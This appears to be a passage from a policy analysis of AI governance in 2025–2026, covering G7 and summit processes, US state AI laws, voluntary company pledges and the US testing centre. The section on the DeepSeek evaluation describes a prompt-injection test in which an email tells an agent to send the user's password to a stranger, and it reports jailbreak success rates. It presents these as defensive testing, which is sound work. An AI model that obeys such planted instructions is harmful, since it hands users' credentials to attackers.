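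In 2023 the G7 agreed on principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Japan had started this work, known as the Hiroshima AI Process, under Prime Minister Kishida. In 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework in which companies voluntarily answer questions about how they manage risks. Officials updated the framework in May 2026, but the G7 leaders did not mention it in their texts at Évian the next month, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

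At least five of the seven leaders who had endorsed the code had left office by then. The process has lasted because officials at the OECD and in ministries have kept it going, which need not depend on leaders' attention. The silence at Évian may not mean much. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, calculates that digital subjects made up 47% of the G7's commitments in 2025 and a smaller share in 2026, but attributes the fall largely to a high number of commitments overall.

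The summits that began at Bletchley Park depended more on leaders. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance told leaders that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* recounts. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* reports that both governments thought it lacked "operational clarity" and did too little on national security.

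Britain refused to sign three days before Kyle renamed the UK institute, which has since grown. A refusal to sign is therefore a poor predictor of how a government will treat its own testing body. Common Dreams reported that India's technology minister hoped for more than 80 endorsements at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) says that the summits have grown in scale and participation and that further hosts are lined up.

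The United States has meanwhile promoted its own texts. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026), and 34 other countries signed the American statement. The administration still sent a White House adviser to the United Nations' first global dialogue on AI in July. In September it discussed AI with China during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

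### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a shared review of the science, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition of this review, the International AI Safety Report, came out in January 2025, days after Trump took office, and named the US Department of Commerce among its backers. American officials commented on drafts of the second edition, published in February 2026, but declined to have the United States named as a backer. Bengio confirmed the decision, and the Department of Commerce did not explain it.

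Work on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* continued after the United States withdrew. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The experts had full control of the content, so the United States could not change it by withdrawing. The report would be more exposed to a change of policy in Britain, which provides its secretariat.

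### What the ties did

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and the EU all dropped, narrowed or delayed part of their AI safety work in 2025 and 2026. No international tie is known to have stopped or softened any of these changes. Such an effect would be hard to detect, because officials rarely announce plans they abandon. But the OECD principles did not protect the passages in the AI RMF, and membership of the network did not keep bias in the UK institute's remit.

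Binding agreements are somewhat more durable, mainly because they delay withdrawal. On the day he revoked Biden's AI order, Trump also ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. The AI order ended at once, but each withdrawal took a year because of a notice period, which none of the AI declarations has.

In the network, the United States seems to have influenced the other members rather than the reverse. They did not persuade it to keep the word "safety", and the network dropped the word too. This may have been a sensible concession, because a network for measurement gave the US centre a task that suited its new mission, and the United States might have left one that still called itself a network of safety institutes. No public document shows that this was the members' reasoning.

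International ties have done more to preserve copies of standards than to preserve the originals. South Korea's rules use the same computing threshold as Biden's revoked executive order, and the network's guidance would keep many of the ideas in AI 800-2 available even if NIST withdrew the draft. But these copies do little to help the people the originals were meant to protect.

One objection is that international texts survive because they require so little. Governments don't need to revoke a declaration they can easily ignore, so its survival doesn't show that it anchors national policy. This is true of the OECD principles, which the United States could contradict without withdrawing from them.

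The Trump administration refused to endorse the Paris statement or the safety report, even though the statement was not binding and the report, as China Daily notes, makes no specific policy recommendations. A government can withhold support from a text that imposes no obligations if it dislikes what the text stands for. ISO/IEC 42001 places substantial demands on the companies that adopt it, yet it survives because no single government controls it. Companies can ignore it, however, unless a customer or a law requires it.

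The objection is strongest for the network. The joint tests took far more work from members than any declaration did, since staff had to translate thousands of prompts and grade the answers by hand. The United States continued to take part in the meetings and the drafting of guidance, where it could promote its own methods, but it did not take part in the tests.

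## State laws and company practice

A state legislature can reward companies for following the AI RMF, even though a federal agency can't make them follow it. Colorado and Texas passed laws that offered a defence in court to companies that followed NIST's guidance. The Texas law is in force, but Colorado repealed its law before it took effect.

The idea came from cybersecurity. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programmes follow a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

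### How each state used the standards

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen tenants or job applicants. A company using such a system needed a risk management programme, which the state would judge partly against "the latest version" of the AI RMF or against ISO/IEC 42001. The act also gave companies a defence if they found and fixed a violation themselves and otherwise followed these standards or an equally strict framework.

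No company used that defence. Legislators first postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and on 27 April a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the act, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. Lawmakers introduced a replacement four days later. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May.

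The legal news site LawFuel reports that the new law dropped the compulsory risk management programmes and, with them, the link to the AI RMF. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, reflected in both the Trump administration's campaign against state laws and the EU's delay of its own AI Act. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the 2024 act, so federal pressure was not the only cause.

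The remaining provisions of Colorado's AI law mostly concern individual rights. Companies will have to tell people before using automated technology in an important decision about them. After a bad outcome, they must explain the decision within 30 days and offer a human review, according to 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. A year earlier, the White House had removed a similar notice requirement from its rules for federal agencies.

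The law replacing the Colorado AI Act is due to start on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has asked for at least twelve more months. The state's lawyers offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected that such a statement would not bind them. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the law to start on time (*A view from DC*, 2026).

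Texas took a lighter approach. Its act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a few intentional uses of AI, such as systems designed to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a violation that a company can't fix carries a fine of $80,000 to $200,000. The firm's summary also suggests that a company escapes liability if it substantially complies with the AI RMF.

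A clause in the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. A company that followed the profile but learned of the violation from the attorney general would probably not qualify under this part of the clause.

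Texas's Republican legislature passed this clause in 2025, a few months after Trump revoked the order under which NIST had written the profile. The clause gave legal force to a document with sections on harmful bias and misinformation while the White House was turning against those subjects.

California's SB 53, which took effect the same day as the Texas act, names no standard. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold used in Biden's revoked order. Each must publish a safety framework explaining, among other things, how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer could follow the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or something else, as long as it explains its approach.

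The developer must then follow its own framework. California can fine it up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. This gives companies a reason to promise little, because they then have less to violate. California partly offsets this by making companies publish and justify any material change within 30 days, so the public can see when a company weakens a promise.

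New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's SB 53. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days for most incidents. In July 2026, the compliance website AI Law Tracker listed the act as enacted and due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's new AI safety act goes further in checking compliance by requiring an independent audit every year, as 葉 notes.

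| Law | Use of outside standards | Edition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Measure of a required programme, and part of a defence | Latest AI RMF | Repealed in May 2026, never in effect |
| Colorado's replacement, 2026 | Required programme dropped | None | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| Texas HB 149, 2025 | Part of a defence | Latest Generative AI Profile | In force |
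| California SB 53, 2025 | Developer must explain how it uses standards | Developer's choice | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Largely modelled on California's | Developer's choice | Due on 1 January 2027 |

### The latest version or a dated one

Suppose a company sells a customer service chatbot in Texas. It regularly tests whether the chatbot spreads false information, because the Generative AI Profile lists this as a risk. In 2027 NIST publishes a new edition without the passages on misinformation, and the company stops the tests to save money. A year later, the company's internal review of the chatbot finds an unrelated violation of the Texas act, and the attorney general sues.

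Under the Texas clause, the company keeps its defence because it complies with the most recent version. If Texas had named the July 2024 edition, the company would no longer be following all of the required text, and a court would have to decide whether its compliance was still "substantial". The company might keep its defence if it missed one of the profile's twelve risks, but it would probably lose it if it missed four or five.

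| What NIST does | Clause citing the latest version | Clause citing the July 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a passage | Company can stop that work and keep its defence | Company must continue the work or risk its defence |
| Adds a passage | Company must do more, perhaps at once | Company can ignore the addition |
| Withdraws the document | Unclear, although a court might accept the last edition | The old text still applies |

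A latest-version clause lets NIST, or the White House acting through it, change what Texas companies must do to qualify for the law's protection without a vote in Texas. Citing a specific version prevents this, but that version becomes outdated. The 2024 profile predates most of today's AI agents, and a company could follow it fully while ignoring the risks that now matter most.

As a compromise, Ohio gives companies a year to adjust to the new edition when a cybersecurity framework changes. This helps with sudden additions but not with deletions. To guard against deletions, a state could name a dated edition and let its attorney general approve later ones, much as the European Commission does when it cites a new edition of a harmonised standard.

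There is also a constitutional reason to cite a dated version of a standard, because some state courts object when a legislature lets an outside body change the law in future. The Texas clause is probably safer than most because it offers companies an optional defence and does not force anyone to follow the profile.

### The federal campaign against state laws

If Congress overrode these state laws, the wording of their references would no longer matter. It considered doing so in 2025, when a budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Texas Governor Greg Abbott explained in a message that he was signing HB 149 because it was unclear what federal law would be. The Senate removed the ban that July by a vote of 99 to 1.

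Trump then tried to weaken the state laws without Congress. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so in his order of 11 December 2025 he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the commerce secretary to list the most burdensome ones, and states on the list could lose some federal broadband funding. He criticised Colorado's act by name and asked White House advisers to draft a federal law to preempt, or override, state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

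The clearest result so far is in Colorado, where the Justice Department joined xAI's case against the state's AI act four months later. But by then legislators had already delayed the act once, and a working group that Governor Polis convened had recommended a narrower law.

In 2026, the White House published proposals for Congress that would preempt state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a summary in the policy database AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), which still listed them as a proposal in July. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June. The draft covers state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), so it would threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act more clearly than Colorado's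 rules on using AI.

Neither proposal appears to have become law by December 2026. The ban under discussion had shrunk from ten years to three, and states were still adding laws. California enacted SB 813 in 2026, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The bill's 2025 drafts would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models.

### Three sets of pledges

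Companies have also made promises directly to governments, most of them with no legal penalty for breaking them.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Biden | South Korea under Yoon and Britain under Sunak | Trump |
| Signatories | 16 companies by July 2024 | 20 companies | Six companies |
| Main promises | Test models for dangers, protect them from theft, share information, label AI-generated content and study social harms | Set limits on risk, publish a safety framework, and hold back a model that can't be kept within the limits | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee |
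| Who checks | Nobody | Anyone who reads the frameworks | An auditor that each company hires |
| Record | Average score of 53% | 12 frameworks published, with a median score of 18% | First deadline on 31 December 2026 |

The 2023 promises were the broadest, covering subjects from weapons to bias and children's safety. The 2026 promises concern how companies supervise themselves, with attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links that last concern to recent incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

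Five of the six signatories of the 2026 accord (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia) had also signed the 2023 pledge. The sixth is xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon signed both earlier pledges but not the 2026 accord.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in 2025 but did not cancel the voluntary pledges AI companies made in 2023. He didn't need to, because a president who dislikes such pledges can stop asking companies about them.

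### How well companies kept them

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments.

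The results varied even more by subject. All 16 companies published what their models could do, but 11 showed no evidence of protecting model weights, the files that a thief would need to copy a model. The average for that commitment was 17%, though the paper gives 22.9% in one place. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

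These scores depend as much on what companies disclose as on what they do. A company might protect its weights well but say little about it to avoid helping thieves. The two scorers also disagreed at first on about a quarter of the answers, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to vague wording in the pledges. It is hard to judge, for example, whether a company has kept a promise to advance privacy.

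Basic compliance with the Seoul commitments was easier to check because each company had to publish a framework. By November 2025, eight of the 20 companies had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Stelling and colleagues scored the other twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, although such limits were central to the Seoul promises. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

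These numbers look worse than they are, because safety rules for nuclear power had decades to develop and one of the scorers had also helped write the benchmark. A fairer comparison is with other AI companies. A developer that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most could do better by adopting practices that already exist. But the study covers only what companies promise, so a company with a high score might not do what it says.

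Companies' safety frameworks have gained some legal support since the 2024 Seoul summit. California requires large developers to publish one, and companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must give theirs to the AI Office. A company that abandoned its framework because the US federal government had lost interest could now face questions from regulators in California and the EU.

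It is too early to score the 2026 accord, but the earlier studies show where its signatories started from.

| Company | Score on the 2023 pledges | Promise of internal audit, 2025 framework | All risk governance, 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 0% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 25% | 49% |
| Google | 77% | 10% | 12% |
| Meta | 67% | 0% | 15% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 0% | 23% |
| xAI | Did not sign | 10% | 16% |

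The accord calls for supervision that these companies had mostly not promised. If they carry it out, Trump, who opposes new AI rules, will have secured more outside checking than Biden's pledges did. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

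The September text had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would form its internal team and hire its auditor by the end of the month. Minimum internal standards would follow by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that same date, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

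The auditors will thus start up to a month before the standards they are meant to check have been written, and the companies will write those standards themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the audits have no completion deadline. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. This is a good question, although Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who can do them.

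The value of an audit depends heavily on what the auditors test. Suppose a company promises to limit access to its model weights. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes three ways to check this. A reviewer could grade the promise as written, which leaves a lot to interpretation. They could turn it into specific controls, such as a list of approved staff and a monthly check of who opened the files. Or they could rate the maturity of the company's whole process. The second method gives the clearest answer, but only if someone writes demanding controls.

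### Who uses the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the AI RMF's users. NIST doesn't register them, and a company can follow the framework without telling anyone. Researchers could track use of the Cybersecurity Framework through companies' annual reports, but no comparable disclosure rule covers AI.

Many of the published adoption figures for the AI RMF come from firms that sell compliance software or audits. If such a firm emails 10,000 companies and 500 reply, of which 300 use the framework, it can truthfully report that 60% of respondents use it. But the true share among the companies contacted could be anywhere from 3% to 98%. The companies that reply are probably more interested in the subject than the rest, so 60% is more likely too high than too low. "Use" could also mean anything from reading the framework once to building a programme around it.

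Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 should be easier to count, because a certification body must issue each one. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic both announced theirs within about a year of the standard's publication. But there seems to be no reliable public total. Even a reliable total would be misleading, because a certificate may cover only one product or division of a large company.

### Whether adoption protects a standard

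Companies that have paid to follow a standard have a reason to defend it. Colorado offers a partial test, because companies there had two years to build risk management programmes before the legislature dropped the requirement. If many of them had wanted to keep it, partly so that their competitors would have to pay as well, their pressure should have had some effect on the votes, but only seven legislators opposed the replacement.

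The test is imperfect. Many companies had probably waited before spending much because the act had not taken effect. Companies could also keep their programmes voluntarily and still welcome the end of the legal duty.

The record of the 2023 pledges fits the idea that companies keep the parts that cost little. Every company published what its models can do, which is also good advertising. Companies scored badly on protecting model weights and paying outsiders to report flaws, which are more expensive. But some low scores have innocent explanations. For example, several signatories hardly develop models of their own, so they had few weights to protect.

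In the 2026 accord, however, six companies agreed, at least on paper, to external audits, even though these cost money and can produce embarrassing findings. They agreed after a series of security incidents, which suggests that companies accept expensive measures when refusing would look worse. Such support may fade once the incidents are forgotten.

The legal defences in state laws give companies a more lasting reason to care about NIST's documents, but which changes companies would oppose depends on how the law refers to those documents. A Texas company benefits as long as the Generative AI Profile exists, so it would have good reason to object if NIST withdrew it. It would have much less reason to object if NIST deleted half the text, because it would get the same protection for less work. If the law named the 2024 edition, the deletion would not reduce the company's work, and the company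 would want NIST to keep the old text available.

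## The US testing centre from mid-2025 to the end of 2026

The companies' pledges and most state laws leave testing of new models largely to the companies that build them. The main civilian US government office that can check their results is NIST's testing centre, which became CAISI in June 2025. Its staff kept testing models through the end of 2026, but that year the centre lost two directors, stopped publishing its assessments and had little visible influence on the government's biggest decisions about frontier models.

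### Agreements, money and staff

The centre has access to unreleased models only because companies allow it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and by spring 2026 the Commerce Department's website also described agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. The centre therefore had access to models from more companies under Trump than under Biden. But as Transformer pointed out in July 2026, no law requires the companies or other federal agencies to act on the centre's findings.

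The budget did not fall when the government changed. The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The loan from the Technology Modernization Fund added about $5 million for the year.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said that people who can test frontier models could easily earn more at a private company, and that he wanted the centre to attract them for "tours of duty".

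The centre has had some success at building a skilled technical staff. Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was its head of AI safety in July 2026, and Transformer wrote that many people rated its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. But the staff was small, and the British institute's was more than three times as large. If that comparison refers to technical staff, the American centre would have had around 30.

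### The evaluation of DeepSeek

The centre's new tasks after the 2025 conversion included testing foreign models. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so the centre ran them on servers it controlled instead of sending its questions to China. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies. Thirteen measured performance, and the others covered security and political content.

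In one kind of security test, a user gives an AI agent an ordinary job, such as sorting email, and one of the emails contains an instruction to send the user's password to a stranger. If the agent obeys, it has been hijacked. The evaluators also used a common jailbreak to test whether the models would answer plainly malicious requests.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Software and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
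| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model, for similar performance |
| Hijacking | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for the American models |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives |

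The jailbreaking result is the most convincing. In the international network's first joint test, differences in method moved one set of scores by about nine points, so the 86-point gap here is very unlikely to come from method alone. However, the result covers only one attack technique, and an American model that resists it might fail against another.

The hijacking ratio is harder to interpret by itself. A twelvefold ratio could mean that one group of agents obeys 12% of malicious instructions and the other 1%, or that they obey 60% and 5%, which would worry a buyer far more. The cost result also depends on which American model the evaluators chose for the comparison.

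The test of political content fits poorly with the rest of the administration's policy. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation from the AI RMF. Two months later, NIST's own centre was counting misleading claims in the answers of Chinese models. The administration could argue that propaganda from a foreign state differs from the opinions of Americans, but measuring either requires somebody to decide which claims are misleading.

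These results also suited the government. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used them to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. His use of them doesn't make them wrong, but readers could trust them more if the centre were equally free to publish unfavourable results about American models.

### The events of 2026

| Date | What happened | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns lost the director's post after four days | The White House |
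| May | A description of three testing agreements disappeared from the Commerce Department's website | The Commerce Department |
| 2 June | An executive order began a voluntary review process for frontier models | Trump |
| June | The centre stopped publishing assessments of models | The administration |
| July or later | Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned | Fall |
| August | Congress began asking about the missing reports | Members of Congress |
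| 29 September | An executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the centre then became CAISSI | Trump |
| November | The Associated Press revealed that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to the White House | Two former officials, speaking anonymously |

The administration needed no vote in Congress for any of its steps, and it did not have to consult the public first.

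Burns was a former Anthropic researcher, and Transformer wrote that observers attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. If a past job at a leading developer can disqualify a candidate, the post will be hard to fill, because few people outside these companies have tested frontier models. A statute giving the director a fixed term would have made the dismissal harder, although Lewis found only weak evidence that fixed terms help agencies last.

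The Commerce Department gave no reason for taking down its description of the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. The agreements probably continued, since two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models as before. But outsiders could no longer use the department's website to check what the companies had agreed to.

The halt to the assessments did more damage. In 2025, a bank deciding whether to use a Chinese model could read the DeepSeek evaluation to see how easily an attacker might hijack the model. From June 2026, the bank would have had to rely on tests by the developer or a private evaluator. State regulators and foreign institutes lost the same information.

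The government has legitimate reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report could show attackers how to exploit a model, and developers may share information with the centre only in confidence. These reasons would justify removing passages or delaying publication, but they don't easily explain why the government stopped the reports altogether.

The centre had stopped publishing reports on how particular models performed, but it could still publish advice on how to test a model. NIST released the centre's draft guide to measuring uplift on 24 November, two weeks after the Associated Press story appeared on ABC News. The story's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

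By August, OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company benefits from expert testing, and a well-regarded federal centre might make Congress less interested in stricter rules. OpenAI's backing still gave the centre a powerful ally in industry, but it had not led to the reports being restored by early November.

Fall was director for a few months. The head of NIST then became acting director while continuing to run the whole agency, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

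### The June order on frontier models

Trump declined to sign one version of an order on frontier models on 21 May, then signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Fortune (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear how much the text had changed. Some people in the industry had expected the government to ask for more than the 30 days it chose.

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process for "covered frontier models". Suppose a developer is training a model that seems unusually good at finding flaws in software. Under the process, the developer and the government would:

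1. Find out whether the model is covered. The developer asks the government, which tests the model's hacking skills against a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the protection of secret networks, makes the decision.
2. Examine the model. If it is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
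3. Choose the trusted partners together. These might be a bank and an electricity company, which could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had it.

The developer could then release the model to the public. It could also refuse to take part at any stage. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release.

Trump had revoked Biden's AI order less than seventeen months earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some tasks in the new order resemble those in the old one, but the orders differ in how they treat companies and in what they direct NIST to do.

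| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' part | Compulsory reports | Voluntary access |
| Main test of which models count | Computing used in training | Skill at cyber operations |
| Who sets or applies that test | The Commerce Department | The director of the NSA |
| What the government receives | Training plans, security measures and red-teaming results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
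| NIST's part | Writes testing guidelines | Gives advice on the design of the process |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

Biden's order would have applied even to developers that preferred not to cooperate. Under Trump's, the government could learn more about the models of developers that do cooperate, because officials can test the models themselves instead of relying on the company's report. Testing also measures ability directly, which matters because a model trained efficiently might stay under a computing threshold and still be very good at breaking into networks.

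The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways dangerous models could be missed: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The definition is based only on cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The order provided no new money for the work.

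The order does not mention the testing centre. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security lead the design of the process and consult NIST through the commerce secretary. The NSA's director must consult other bodies before deciding that a model is covered, but NIST is not among them.

The NSA is a reasonable choice for this job, since it knows more about hacking than NIST does and already handles classified material. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it may value the skills that make a model dangerous to everyone else. Outsiders can't check a classified benchmark, but they could read the methods behind the DeepSeek evaluation.

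Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the NSA's AI Security Center a role in working with industry on the security of advanced AI, possibly including joint testing. Two US government centres could therefore examine the same companies' models, and the NSA's has far more powerful backing. However, Transformer reported that the NIST centre was expected to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was preparing that summer.

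### Who decided on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the government put export controls, which stop a company from supplying a technology to foreigners without permission, on Anthropic's frontier models Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had to suspend access to them. The case shows how much the centre's tests mattered when the government had to make an urgent decision about a model.

The centre seems to have tested the technology a few days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the technology could do. The Commerce Department then imposed the controls. The department contains both NIST and the office that administers export controls, so the centre's results only had to pass from one part of the department to another.

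According to Transformer, however, the real decision came out of a struggle between people with access to the president. They included White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, treasury secretary Scott Bessent, former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick, whose department formally made the decision, appears to have had less influence. Transformer also cites a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the first discussions, and nobody from the centre is on it.

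Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Another White House economic official pushed for terms that industry would like better. The centre also had only a minor role when the government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later approved it.

Nothing in the public record shows that the test results changed the decision to impose the controls, their terms or the effort to lift them. Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence, but it relied partly on unnamed sources. The article also argues for a stronger centre, so its author had some reason to emphasise the existing one's weakness.

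The tests might have influenced officials without leaving a public record. Officials had to learn from someone that the models were good at cyberattacks, and Fall's meetings could have shaped what they asked Anthropic to do. If the centre had found the models harmless, Bessent and Wiles might have had an easier argument. But the centre published no assessment, so nobody outside the government can compare its findings with the officials' actions.

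Even an influential centre would not have made this decision alone. Blocking a product affects trade, national security and a company's survival, and elected governments normally leave such choices to senior officials. The British institute doesn't decide which models companies can release either. It is fairer to expect that the decision-makers would have the test results and would have to explain any decision that went against them, but no US law or order required this.

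### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

In Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", published on 29 September 2026, Trump ordered US agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (The White House, 2026; Stanciuc, 2026). He had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stanciuc, 2026). He then held a poll on social media, in which nearly two-thirds of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

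The order defines "super intelligence" using federal law's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The bank's loan model in the earlier example would therefore count, although researchers usually use the term for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human.

The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence” and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes* (2026) gives the fullest account of the order's scope. Agencies must use the new words in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other "non-statutory materials", as far as the law allows. Statutory terms are exempt, and existing regulations, contracts, grants and earlier documents keep their wording unless someone changes them separately.

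| Item | Where its wording comes from | Effect of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Federal definition of AI | The 2020 statute | None |
| NIST's duty to work on an AI risk framework | The 2020 statute | None |
| Title of the January 2023 framework | An earlier NIST document | None for now |
| Title of any revised framework | A future NIST document | Probably "super intelligence" |
| NIST's web page on AI | NIST | Changed the next day |
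| Name of the testing centre | A decision by the commerce secretary | Changed by October |

The first two items come from the same act, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Trump needs Congress to change them and could not have done so by executive order, so the exemption was legally necessary. The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition of super intelligence that could go into law. The draft also had to cover whether the new term should replace the old one in existing statutes.

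The centre had no such protection. Its name existed only because a commerce secretary had chosen it, and the administration replaced it within weeks.

The 2020 act only partly protects the framework, because NIST can change anything the act does not specify, including the title. The agency could publish the next edition as the Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework and still fully meet its duty under the act.

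If NIST published a successor to the Generative AI Profile under a different name, a company relying on the Texas defence might have to argue in court over whether the successor counted as a new version of the profile. Wiley warns more generally that federal language may diverge from the terms in state laws, international standards and companies' policies.

The change also took up staff time. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) uses internal documents and recordings to describe how senior NASA officials pushed to speed up the switch while employees raised concerns. For an office as small as the testing centre, even a few days spent on new web pages and templates would be a noticeable but temporary distraction.

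### Closer to the White House

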